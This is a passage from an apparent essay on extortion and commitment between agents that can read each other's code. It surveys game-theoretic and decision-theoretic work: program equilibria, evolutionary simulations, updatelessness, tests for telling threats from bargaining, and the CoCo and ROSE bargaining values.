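He also asks what would happen if Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten didn't coordinate, she could extort them one at a time. If they did, each would have less for her to take, and she would still have to fear them all. If she threatened all ten at once, each might hold out in the hope that the others would pay, and anyone who paid might still have the threat carried out against them. Baumann thinks splitting up might therefore be a useful defence, but he isn't confident that it would work.

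Agents that can read one another's code can also deal with free-riders by punishing any member whose program doesn't punish extortionists. Kalai and colleagues note that their theorem extends to more than two players if the punishers can coordinate, so a population that reliably punishes extortion can be stable. Unfortunately, so can a population that punishes anyone who refuses to pay Alice. Third parties strengthen deterrence, but the theorem does not determine whether they will use it against the extortionist or the target.

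### What happens when successful programs spread

Even where players can't reason their way to a single equilibrium, populations might settle on one. Suppose many Alices and many Bobs meet at random, using the four programs in the table, and programs with higher payoffs become more common.

Alices who threaten become more common when more than a third of the Bobs pay, and rarer when fewer do, because threatening then loses money. Among the Bobs, PayBot does better than RefuseBot whenever anybody threatens, and equally well when nobody does. Each outbreak of threats therefore raises the share of Bobs who pay, even if the threats then die out. Once that share passes a third, extortion takes over. The no-threat equilibrium can erode in this way, but the extortion equilibrium is stable, because Alice and Bob would each lose by leaving it.

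Adding Extortionist gives refusal a benefit, because RefuseBot saves 1,000 each time it meets one. But RefuseBot loses 9,000 more than PayBot to each Alice who threatens everybody, so it spreads only if Extortionists outnumber those Alices by more than nine to one.

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied a related case in which agents who can recognise each other's strategies bargain over a pie. Obstinate agents demand a fixed share whoever they meet, while sophisticated (or "responsive") agents take the most that the other side's demand leaves them. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split.

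An agent that demands the whole pie gets everything from responsive agents and nothing from those who insist on half, so its average payoff is the share of responsive agents in the population. Agents who insist on half always get half, so greed fails as long as they make up more than half the population. Similarly, extortion fails when enough Bobs visibly refuse. The same would hold for Schwarz's proud agent, who prefers mutual ruin to giving in, if others can see its pride.

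Ellingsen found that sophisticated agents survive in noisier environments. Their flexibility attracts greedy demands, so bargaining sometimes ends in conflict. Random changes of strategy can undermine the equal split even when the pie has a fixed size. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) found this in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm* by simulating 100 agents who copied successful strategies and occasionally picked one at random. In simulations without responsive agents, the equal split emerged quickly and lasted.

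When the simulation allowed responsive agents, they could gradually replace the obstinate ones, because both types got half as long as nobody was greedy. In one run of 50,000 periods, the equal split held for most of the first half. Then a few agents began demanding the whole pie, did very well against the responsive agents, and spread until almost nobody was left to concede to them. Average payoffs fell close to zero, and the equal split took nearly 10,000 periods to return. Dawid and Dermietzel found that the collapses were much shorter when agents copied the best performer in the whole population.

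Bob's refusal policy is likely to be harder to sustain than a norm of equal splits. An agent who insists on half gets half the pie in most encounters and nothing when bargaining fails, whereas Bob gains nothing by meeting Alice and loses 10,000 if she carries out her threat.

Noise can also help refusal survive. The Ultimatum Game has equilibria in which responders reject low offers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) show that learning can readily lead to these equilibria when responders behave more randomly than proposers, which they argue is likely given the game's payoffs. In the extortion game, a steady supply of new refusers might likewise offset the drift towards paying. But a responder who turns down $1 loses only $1, while a Bob who refuses a committed Alice loses 9,000 more than if he had paid, so the Bobs have a much stronger incentive to learn not to refuse.

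Results for readable programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are more hopeful. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs that could read one another. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. The suspicious proof-searching program was the only one that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. This is weak evidence about extortion, because both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas Alice gains nothing by moving from the extortion equilibrium to the no-threat equilibrium.

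Some birds face a conflict closer to Alice and Bob's. Certain cuckoos and cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and destroy the nests of hosts that reject the eggs. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) models how this retaliation evolves. In the model, some hosts accept the foreign egg at once, some always reject it, and some reject the first egg but give in after the parasite destroys their nest.

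The populations cycled. When few parasites retaliated, hosts did best by rejecting first. Retaliation then benefited parasites, because it changed what those hosts did next. Once retaliation was common, hosts did better to accept immediately. Retaliation then became unnecessary, parasites that didn't retaliate took over, and rejecting became worthwhile again. The model has an equilibrium, but any small disturbance moves the populations away from it.

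Whenever any parasites retaliated, hosts that always rejected did worse than hosts that gave in after retaliation, so Abou Chakra and colleagues dropped the always-rejecting hosts from their analysis of the cycle. A host gains nothing from its firmness in this model, because a parasite can't recognise a firm host before choosing a nest. But Bob can show Alice his code before she decides whether to threaten him.

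## What if the extortionist ignores the target's refusal?

Showing Alice his code protects Bob only if she acts on what she reads. His refusal deters her because it holds whatever her code contains, so she can't get the money by making her threat firmer. But Alice can also make a threat that holds whatever Bob's code contains, and then he does better to pay. If both commit in this way, she presses the button, he loses 10,000 and she loses 500.

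### The same reasoning on both sides

Suppose each agent can either adjust to what it reads or ignore it. An Alice who adjusts binds herself to the threat only if she predicts that Bob will pay. A Bob who adjusts pays only if he predicts that she has bound herself. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob adjusts | Bob refuses whatever he reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice adjusts** | 0, 0 or +1,000, −1,000 | 0, 0 |
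| **Alice threatens whatever she reads** | +1,000, −1,000 | −500, −10,000 |

When both adjust to each other, there are two possible outcomes. If Alice expects refusal, she makes no threat and Bob loses nothing by refusing. If she expects payment, she commits to the threat and he pays. Which one occurs depends on how the programs resolve their circular predictions, for example on the answer a simulation gives when it reaches a random cut-off.

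Whether the usual result is no threat or a payment, one agent has a reason to ignore the other's code. Alice can turn no threat into a payment by ignoring Bob's code, provided he still reads hers, and Bob can turn a payment into no threat by ignoring Alice's code, provided she still reads his. This works only by changing what the other agent does, so it is useless against an agent that also ignores its opponent's code.

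Suppose both think that an encounter between two adjusters is equally likely to end either way. Alice then does better to ignore Bob's code if she thinks there is more than an even chance that he adjusts. Bob does better to ignore hers only if he is about 95% sure that she adjusts, because he loses much more if he is wrong. If Alice puts the chance at 60% and Bob at 96%, it is sensible for each to ignore the other's code given what they believe, and the threat is carried out.

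Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) reports a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which only the blackmailer can choose a tactic by predicting the other side's response. Baron Chastity can reveal his affair with the Countess of Rectitude, which would cost each of them 100, and he wants her to pay him 10 to keep quiet. Each of his four possible tactics fixes what he will do if she pays and what he will do if she doesn't. He works out how she would respond to each tactic if she took it as a fixed fact. She would pay only if he would reveal the affair when she refuses and keep quiet when she pays, so he chooses that tactic.

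The revelation would hurt the Baron as much as the Countess, but this doesn't restrain him because he is certain she will pay. Armstrong remarks that the Baron could add a promise to burn down his own palace without changing anything.

Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage" because the Baron considers how the Countess would respond to each of his tactics, while she treats his tactic as settled. Armstrong argues that two agents can't both hold this position over each other, because each would assume that the other only reacts, and they can't both be right. The Countess's brother could protect her by threatening to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her, but only if the brother has this vantage over the Baron.

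The model assumes which agent has the vantage, but mutual code-reading gives it to neither. One commenter on Armstrong's post raised this problem by asking what stops the Countess from having committed never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins, and a third objected that an agent's source code commits it from the start, so neither commitment comes first. If the third commenter is right, a Baron and a Countess whose code commits them to conflicting policies will both refuse to back down.

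### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Arbital shows how the same problem arises in logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes functional decision theory. Its example adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player chooses Nuke, both get −100. The other payoffs can stay as before, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a defector against a cooperator, who gets 0.

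Player 1 is a causal reasoner who moves first. Player 2 uses logical decision theory and sees Player 1's move before choosing, so it needs a policy that assigns a response to each of Player 1's three possible moves. There are 27 such policies. Player 2 considers what Player 1 would do given each one and finds that the best policy is to defect if Player 1 cooperates and to choose Nuke otherwise.

Player 1 can predict this. Cooperating gives 0 and anything else gives −100, so Player 1 cooperates and Player 2 gets 4. Player 1 would have been better off if both had defected. Player 2 never has to use Nuke, because Player 1 has already changed its move in response to the policy.

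Now Player 2 meets a cleverer opponent, which simulates Player 2's choice of policy and chooses Nuke unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. Player 2 goes through its 27 policies again and finds that unconditional cooperation leads to 0 and the other 26 lead to −100. It therefore cooperates unconditionally, and the opponent defects and collects 4.

In both encounters, Player 2 takes the other player's way of responding as given and looks for the policy with the best result. It therefore extorts a player who reacts to its policies, but is extorted by one who has arranged to react badly to every policy but one. Arbital concedes that the theory's formula resists only simple blackmailers, those who "take a simulated 'No' for an answer". A still cleverer opponent could in turn extort the one that extorts Player 2. Two opponents that each insist on the other's unconditional cooperation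 would both get −100.

Armstrong analysed an earlier version, also by Yudkowsky, in *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The Baron can again make the Countess respond to his policy. Without nuclear weapons, his best tactic is to copy her move, and they both cooperate. With nuclear weapons, his best tactic is to defect if she cooperates and destroy them both if she doesn't. So this power leads to cooperation when the worst available punishment is defection, and to extortion when a much worse one is available.

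Yudkowsky, quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), says a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless some other agent is willing to accept a loss to punish its way of deciding. Nobody has a reason to threaten Nuke against a rock that always defects, because the rock won't respond. An agent that would respond to such a threat should therefore ignore it as the rock does, while remaining able to accept mutually beneficial trades.

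The post's counterexample is an attacker who nukes rocks as well. The attacker accepts the loss from nuking a few of them to show everyone else that turning into a rock is no escape, so that its other victims stay obedient. Each side then wants to be the one that never yields.

How plausible this attacker is depends on the payoffs. It gains 3 from each victim, scoring 4 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Nuking a rock lowers its score by 101, so each rock it destroys must deter at least 34 victims from refusing. But a rock also gains very little, since it gets 1 by defecting where a victim gets 0. Becoming a rock is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being nuked is below 1 in 101. Alice, by contrast, needs to frighten only one later target to make up for what she loses by pressing her button.

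### The no-blackmail equilibrium

The theory's formula implies that Player 2 should surrender. This conflicts with the spirit of the theory, expressed in Arbital's principle that extortion should never pay, which implies that Player 2 should resist. Deriving such a "no-blackmail equilibrium" in a general way, within an otherwise appealing system, "remains an open problem in the field".

No later work appears to have solved this problem. It seems hard because, by the folk theorem, extortion and refusal are both program equilibria. A proof that only refusal is rational therefore has to use something besides the players' payoffs and their ability to read each other's code. The proof also has to leave conditional cooperation intact. A program that defects unless its opponent cooperates has the same form as one that chooses Nuke unless its opponent cooperates, so a rule to ignore every conditional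 punishment would disable the copy-matching program as well as the extortionist.

In a later research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, still acknowledges that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to divide what they are bargaining over.

### Does updatelessness help?

Many people who expect refusal to work rely on updateless reasoning. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that causal decision theory recommends paying a blackmailer but also recommends building agents that refuse. An updateless agent avoids this inconsistency because it follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand, and a blackmailer who predicts its refusal leaves it alone.

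*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, uses a different calculation to justify refusal. Since a blackmailer responds to how the agent decides, an agent who has just received a blackmail letter and is considering refusal should imagine a world in which she refuses and so never received the letter. This sounds odd because she is holding the letter, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory also has agents imagine impossible things, such as outwitting a predictor who is never wrong.

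Both arguments assume that the blackmailer would not have threatened someone who refuses to pay. If Alice threatens everybody, refusing does not prevent her threat, and the same calculation favours paying. If Bob is known to refuse and Alice threatens him anyway, the threat is evidence that she threatens everybody, because an extortionist who had read and heeded his code would have left him alone. An updateless Bob still refuses, because his policy was the best one given what he believed beforehand. But an updateless Alice can use the same reasoning to justify threatening him anyway.

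Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) develops this into an argument against the view that updateless agents will avoid conflict. It grants that an agent might manage to decide updatelessly when the stakes are high, and might convince others that it does, though DiGiovanni considers both large assumptions. An updateless agent wants to avoid acting on information that would weaken its bargaining position, including knowledge of the other agent's demands. If neither agent acts on that knowledge, it is as though they had chosen simultaneously, which puts them in the game of Chicken.

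In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. With one set of payoffs, it looks like this:

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 dares** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, a driver should dare if the chance that the other will swerve is above about 95%. Two drivers who are each 96% confident that the other will swerve will both dare and crash. Their confidence might be reasonable, for instance if nearly everyone they had met before had swerved. DiGiovanni stresses that nothing guarantees that updateless agents start with the same beliefs, so each may choose the best policy given its own beliefs and still end up with the outcome that both like least.

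DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and thinks fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. The objection is to being confident that conflict won't happen. Updatelessness can protect an agent from a foolish commitment made before it had thought of an obvious compromise, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid depending on the other side.

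### What each side has to assume

DiGiovanni argues that making fair demands and applying Yudkowsky's rule to unfair ones solves the bargaining problem only under one of two assumptions.

The first is that virtually all agents capable enough to bargain over high stakes will follow the same policy. If they have to commit before they can talk, they must share a way of deciding and know that they share it. DiGiovanni doubts this for several reasons. Agents may face such decisions before they are very sophisticated. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation, or in which evidence about other agents they notice. There might be a single best method for a problem that involves no other agents, but the best way to bargain depends on whom one expects to bargain with, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

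The second assumption is that the other agent will choose its policy as the best response to one's own. DiGiovanni asks why one should be confident of that, when "you aren't choosing your policy as a function of theirs". A commenter suggested that an agent could read its opponent's code, see that the opponent will reject a high demand, and moderate its demand. DiGiovanni replied that the agent making the high demand can use the same argument, since its opponent can read its code and see that it won't moderate.

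Extortionists need a similar assumption. If Alice threatens everybody, she profits only if enough targets adjust to her and those targets can verify that she can't withdraw her threat. She must also expect either that few targets will refuse or that seeing refusers punished will make enough others pay. If most targets followed a known policy of refusal, she would lose money by ignoring it. In the button game, Bob needs to be much surer that Alice will adjust than she needs to be that he will. But targets may find it easier to agree on refusal than extortionists find it to agree on anything, since all targets gain when threats become unprofitable.

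### Learning costs bargaining power

An agent that ignores some of what it learns gives up chances to correct its mistakes. Suppose Bob believes that 95% of would-be extortionists adjust to their targets. He expects refusing everybody to cost him an average of 500 per extortionist, and being known to pay to cost him 1,000, so he commits to refusing. Later he discovers that only half of them adjust, which means that refusing costs him an average of 5,000 per extortionist.

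The target could have written his program to start paying once more than a tenth of extortionists ignored refusals. But extortionists who read the program would have a reason to push the share above a tenth, because every target with the same program would then pay. If his program doesn't depend on the share, he avoids giving them this reason, but he may be stuck with a policy that no longer suits his circumstances.

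The same applies to facts that Bob could work out by thinking. Reasoning about Alice's incentives might convince him that she will threaten everybody, and then he would be inclined to pay. An agent might even want to bind itself before it had thought about the problem at all, which is when it is most likely to make a stupid commitment. It can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

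Defenders of updatelessness object that this makes it sound like a fear of information. They say an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and still stay firm, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted.

This is a fair description of the theory, but it moves the difficulty to the earlier self, which has to decide, with the little it knows, which facts should be allowed to change the agent's behaviour. Letting behaviour depend on more facts helps the agent avoid collisions but also makes it easier to exploit. Agents with different starting beliefs will strike this balance differently, and two that lean towards firmness can still collide.

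Greater intelligence doesn't obviously fix this either. As an agent gets smarter, it becomes easier for it to beat a particular human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself, because the copy gets smarter too. Avoiding conflict may be partly like playing against a copy, since smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate and also better ways to gain an edge over one another.

It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better. An agent that always adjusts to its opponent avoids every destructive conflict but loses a little to anyone firmer. If an agent instead commits fully to its early beliefs, it gains a lot when they are right but may not survive when they are wrong.

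### Reducing the damage when neither side yields

If collisions can't be ruled out, agents can try to make them less destructive. Yudkowsky proposed that two bargainers with different ideas of fairness each prepare a list of outcomes, starting with the one they consider fair. Each later outcome is worse for the agent that wrote the list and slightly worse for the other agent, for example payoffs of 100 and 100, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The two lists should meet somewhere. The result wastes a little value but is far better than a fight, and neither agent gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

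DiGiovanni argues that the two sides may not both take part. A hostile AI that expects its counterpart to back down from a real fight has a reason to opt out, because under the procedure the counterpart would no longer fear a fight and might demand more. The counterpart could promise not to, but to believe this, the hostile AI would have to verify what its counterpart would have demanded without the procedure, which is harder than verifying what it will do.

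The Center on Long-Term Risk works on a broader class of remedies, which it calls safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. In one version, the agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they abide by the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair.

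Another version gives an agent a surrogate goal, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. Bob could design his program to value a worthless token enough that Alice would rather threaten the token than his money. The program would pay as often as before. If it refused and Alice carried out her threat, Bob would lose only the token.

This would remove most of the harm from a collision without deciding who should give way. Alice would still collect her payments, so it doesn't defend against extortion itself. Whether agents would adopt it also depends on questions that the Center's agenda lists as open, including how agents can be sure that others won't bargain harder once conflict is less harmful to them, and what happens if they prefer different remedies. The agenda warns that an AI, or the people overseeing it, might make a hasty commitment that rules out such remedies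 later.

### Stones

The strongest defence of refusal is that Alice gains nothing by ignoring Bob's code. Suppose she replaces herself with a stone that has the word "threat" painted on it, so that nothing Bob does can affect her. Bob should treat the stone as he would have treated Alice. If an agent turned itself into a stone because it expected people to give way to stones, giving way rewards that decision. Agents that refuse threats whether or not the threatener can still change its mind will face fewer of them.

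Large firms do something similar when they let customers speak only to staff who have no authority to improve an offer. The staff really can't give way, but the firm arranged this because of how customers respond.

A target can treat a stone as a threatener and still give in to it some of the time. In the Chicken game above, suppose the drivers consider it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives them 2 each on average. If one driver is a stone that always dares and the other swerves with probability *p*, the stone gets 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is below 2 as long as *p* is less than about 97.1%. So the other driver can swerve 97% of the time and it would still be a mistake to become a stone. This is the capped rate of concession that Bob could use against Alice.

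This deterrence harms the responder whenever a stone appears anyway. A driver facing a stone loses 1 by always swerving, nearly 4 on average by swerving 97% of the time, and 100 by never swerving. The extra loss from swerving 97% of the time is small because the stone gives up 2 and risks −100 for the sake of 5, so a small chance of a crash is enough to deter it. Alice risks only 500 to gain 1,000, so Bob can concede to her only a third of the time, and he loses 7,000 on average if a stone threatens him. The defence therefore does the responder little harm against attackers who would suffer badly from their own threats, but much more against those who wouldn't.

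It also fails to explain why the stone should be the one to back down. A stone's designer could reason that Bob's refusal is itself a stone, made in the hope that extortionists would give way to it. Bob can reply that he is only defending himself, while Alice is threatening to do something she would never otherwise do. That difference is real, but it comes from the baseline, not from the idea of ignoring the other side's code.

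### Boulders

A target shouldn't apply the rule about stones to everything that ignores its refusal. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or an animal too simple to model drivers. Refusing to swerve wouldn't reduce the number of rolling boulders. But if Bob swerves for real boulders and stands firm against artificial ones, Alice has a reason to look like a real one. She might also gain by being as simple as possible, because an agent that never models its targets looks more like part of nature than one that does.

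A natural boulder rolls because of gravity and would be there whatever drivers did, but an artificial one is there because someone expected drivers to swerve. Bob should swerve for the first and treat the second as a threat, even if they look the same and even if its maker never thought about him in particular. Where he can't tell them apart, he can refuse to swerve just often enough to make imitating natural boulders unprofitable.

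This requires Bob to know, or at least estimate, where a danger came from, and reading code helps him little with that. A program that threatens everybody can be three lines long, and its text is the same whether a designer wrote it after studying how targets behave or copied it without thinking about targets.

How far an imitator can exploit this depends on how common real accidents are. Suppose Bob meets ten accidental dangers a year, and each will cost him 10,000 unless he pays 1,000 to avert it. Alice can build devices that look just like them, on the same terms as her button. If Bob always pays, he loses 1,000 for each danger, real or fake. If he never pays, the fakes stop but accidents cost him 100,000 a year, so refusing is better than always paying only if he would otherwise face more than 90 fakes a year. If he pays one time in three, the fakes stop being profitable and the accidents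 cost him 70,000 a year, so this beats always paying once he would otherwise face more than 60. If he would face fewer than 60, he does best to pay for everything, and Alice can collect from him indefinitely.

An extortionist who wants money has trouble disguising a threat as an accident, because the money has to reach somebody. If Bob has to send $1,000 to an account that Alice controls to avert a danger, he has good reason to think that she created the danger. A demand that he stay out of a market or leave a road clear is easier to disguise, because whoever benefits doesn't have to collect anything from him.

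## Can a target tell an extortionist from a hard bargainer?

Extortionist returned the word THREATEN, so Bob's Guard program only had to look for that word. A real program would return something more like "if you send $1,000, do this; if you don't, do that". Ordinary commercial offers have the same form. A seller hands over the car if the buyer pays and keeps it if the buyer doesn't. To punish extortionists, Bob first needs a way to tell threats from ordinary bargaining by reading code.

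### Three tests

The most natural test compares the outcome with a baseline. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann defines trade as a change in the agents' actions that leaves both better off than the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to leave the other worse off than the default unless it hands something over. Retaliation harms both agents, but an agent retaliates only after the other has done something harmful or uncooperative.

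Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the moves. The threatener can let the default happen or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if he resists, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down. For a true threat, surrender must be the threatener's best outcome and worse for the victim than the default, and carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than backing down. The threat is extortion if carrying it out would also leave the victim worse off than the default. Alice's button meets all these conditions. A seller who walks away from a sale doesn't meet the last one, because the buyer is back where he started.

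Another test, from Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, is whether the threatener would act even against someone known never to pay. Armstrong contrasts an extortionist, who hurts people unless they give him something, with a brinkman, who blows up a deal unless he gets better terms. If an extortionist has twenty targets and one resists, hurting that one keeps the other nineteen in line, so he may even welcome the refusal. A brinkman who blows up a deal only gets fewer and worse offers afterwards. Bob can apply this test by running Alice's program against RefuseBot, the dummy that never concedes.

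The last test, which builds on Schelling's distinction between two kinds of threat, is whether the threatener would lose anything by carrying out the threat. A lender that warns it will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying the mortgage is only stating what it would do anyway, because it would want the house. Armstrong's *Semi open thread blackmail*, a discussion started to collect borderline cases, describes a carmaker who has agreed to build a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1, green paint £150, and the buyer wants black. The carmaker then commits to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. He would never commit to spending the extra £149 if he didn't expect the buyer to give in.

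Here is how the tests come out on six cases:

| | Leaves the target below the baseline? | Costs the one who does it? | Would happen to someone known never to give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice presses the button, with no other targets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice presses it while nineteen other targets watch | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes |
| A lender repossesses a house | Depends on the baseline | No | Yes |
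| A seller walks away from a profitable sale | No | Yes | Only if it protects his price elsewhere |
| A court jails a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob presses his counter-button | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alice with an audience, the court and Bob's counter-button get almost the same answers, so even all three tests together can't tell them apart.

### Where the tests misfire

The baseline test works only if both sides accept the same baseline. Armstrong points out that in the Cuban missile crisis, the American baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet baseline was that a country could station missiles on its allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as the one making threats.

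One contributor to the blackmail thread gives a domestic example of the same problem, in which one member of a couple, B, says "if you do the dishes I will do the laundry". This is a fair offer if nobody has yet agreed who does what. But if custom already assigns the laundry to B, then "unless you do the dishes, I won't do laundry" is blackmail. The actions and payoffs are identical, and the custom that separates the two cases isn't in either person's code. Bob might try to find Alice's default by running her program against a dummy that owns nothing and never responds, in effect a rock. When someone in the thread suggested something similar, Armstrong replied that defining the rock is much the same problem as defining the status quo.

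Alice could also claim that she is only describing how her program works. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* distinguishes warnings, which inform people about the game they are already playing, from threats, which try to change it. "If you take the last slice I'll punch you" is a threat, but a bystander who reports the same danger is giving a warning. The distinction is less clear when speakers report their own fixed intentions. Schiller informally asked people whether the sign "Trespassers will be shot" was a threat or a warning and got mixed answers. When code is readable, almost any threat can pass as a warning, since the program settled what Alice would do before Bob arrived. Reading her code does help Bob detect threats that people only hint at so that they can deny them later, because the condition is in the program even if nobody states it.

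Most of these tests classify legal penalties as extortion. Baumann gives the example of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. If an egoist would otherwise walk past, the law threatens to make him worse off unless he gives up his time, which is technically extortion. Baumann thinks people accept such laws because the average person is better off with them. Whether a rule benefits the average person seems a better guide than any of the three tests, but Bob can't find that out from Alice's code, because he would need a model of everyone the rule affects.

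Both tests also have trouble with refusals to trade. Under the cost test, any seller who gives up a profitable sale to hold out for more is an extortionist. The baseline test avoids this result, but it also exempts a buyer with no competitors who refuses to buy. When a commenter brought up Walmart squeezing its suppliers, Armstrong replied that a small supplier with only one possible buyer has to sell, so "I won't buy from you" amounts to "I will ruin you". He would call that extortion, although the buyer is legally free to go elsewhere.

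Testing with only RefuseBot misses the original Extortionist, which leaves refusers alone. Bob could fix this by comparing how RefuseBot and PayBot fare. Against Extortionist, PayBot loses 1,000 and RefuseBot loses nothing, so a reputation for conceding is harmful. Against a seller who asks $1,000 for a car worth $1,500 to the buyer, PayBot gains 500 and RefuseBot gains nothing, so a reputation for agreeing is useful. This comparison needs no baseline, but it clears the Alice who threatens everybody, because PayBot loses 1,000 to her and RefuseBot loses 10,000, which makes paying look like a good deal.

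The cost test has a similar gap. Suppose a tabloid has offered a baron $100,000 for a countess's letters, and he offers to sell them to her for $50,000. One contributor says most people would call this blackmail, but the test does not count it as extortion because publishing would earn the baron money. The contributor still thinks the test is useful for deciding how to respond. The countess should commit to refusing a baronet who would have to pay to publish, because her refusal would deter him, but it would not deter the baron. Alice could exploit this gap by rewriting her own goals so that she enjoys pressing the button. She would then lose nothing by carrying out her threat, and Bob would have to ask where her preference came from, as he did with the boulder.

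Bob's own defence can also fail the tests. Armstrong notes that resisting brinkmanship closely resembles brinkmanship, since both sides threaten to stop the deal unless they get their terms. Bob can answer that his counter-button is retaliation, but this depends on the baseline. If Alice uses a different baseline, she will see her own button as the counter-button.

### Dividing the gains without classifying anyone

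Another approach doesn't require deciding who is threatening whom. The agents agree on a formula that turns any game into a pair of payoffs, and they pay each other whatever the formula requires. The best-known such formula is the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), set out in Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011). It assumes that players can make binding agreements and pay each other, and that they value money linearly.

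Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors in a town with 80 customers at the airport and 200 at the beach. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers there equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

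Left to themselves, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. They could earn $680 with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. To divide the $680, the CoCo value splits the game into two parts:

- In the cooperative part, both players get half of their combined payoff. The best outcome gives each of them 340.
- In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Both do best at the beach, where vendor 1 wins 100 and vendor 2 loses 100.

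Adding the parts gives $440 to vendor 1 and $240 to vendor 2. In practice, vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 to work at the airport.

Bob does much worse under the formula. In the competitive part, pressing the button is worth half of (10,000 − 500) to Alice, or $4,750. The cooperative part is zero, because the best joint outcome is that nobody presses a button. The formula therefore has Bob pay Alice $4,750, nearly five times what she demanded. His counter-button would reduce that payment by only $500.

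*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, argues that this rule rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. A player who gains an option that is harmless to them, but that another player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can ask for $500. Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, that an extra option never makes a player worse off. In Chicken, an extra option can hurt. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well because others swerve, but if the car had one, the others would demand that the driver swerve.

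Diffractor first suggested that the fallback if talks fail should be an outcome in which each player's action is the best response to the other's, so that nobody picks a fallback only because it hurts. Alice's button would then be useless, since pressing it is never her best response. But many games have several such fallbacks, and the players would have to agree on one. A commenter added that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback.

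In Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), a hypothetical coin toss gives one player the initiative. That player chooses an action, assumes the other will respond in their own best interest, and pays just enough to get a better response. The other player then moves them both to the best joint outcome and keeps what is left over. Each player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two results of the toss.

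If vendor 1 has the initiative, he goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would follow and earn 100, so vendor 1 pays him 20 to take the airport instead, leaving vendor 1 with 580 and vendor 2 with 100. If vendor 2 has the initiative, he goes to the beach, where vendor 1 would join him and earn 300. Vendor 2 could pay him 60 to take the airport and keep 140 for himself. But they earn more together if vendor 1 takes the beach and vendor 2 the airport, so they swap, with vendor 2 still getting 140 and vendor 1 the remaining 540. The averages over the two cases are 560 for vendor 1 and 120 for vendor 2, so the weaker vendor gets half of what the CoCo value gives him.

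Bob does much better under the ROSE value. If Alice has the initiative and presses the button, Bob is ruined whatever he does, so he has no reason to pay her and she loses $500. Both players therefore get 0, and a more destructive button wouldn't get Alice any more.

A conditional threat still works. Suppose Alice can install the device described earlier, which presses the button unless $1,000 arrives by noon. If she has the initiative, she installs it and Bob's best response is to pay. If Bob has the initiative, he refuses to pay and her best response is not to install it. On average she gets $500. She would get more if she demanded more, but the same $500 if the button destroyed a million dollars, because her gain depends on her demand and not on the damage she could do. Diffractor therefore calls the ROSE value threat-resistant rather than threat-proof, and later reported a candidate that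 handles conditional threats but still needed a lot of work.

The formula doesn't avoid baselines entirely either. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. Throwing it away gains him nothing, so under the ROSE value the customer pays him about a cent. If both must agree to a sale, they instead split the gains evenly. Someone has to decide which moves each player can make alone, which is much like choosing a baseline.

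### What mistakes cost

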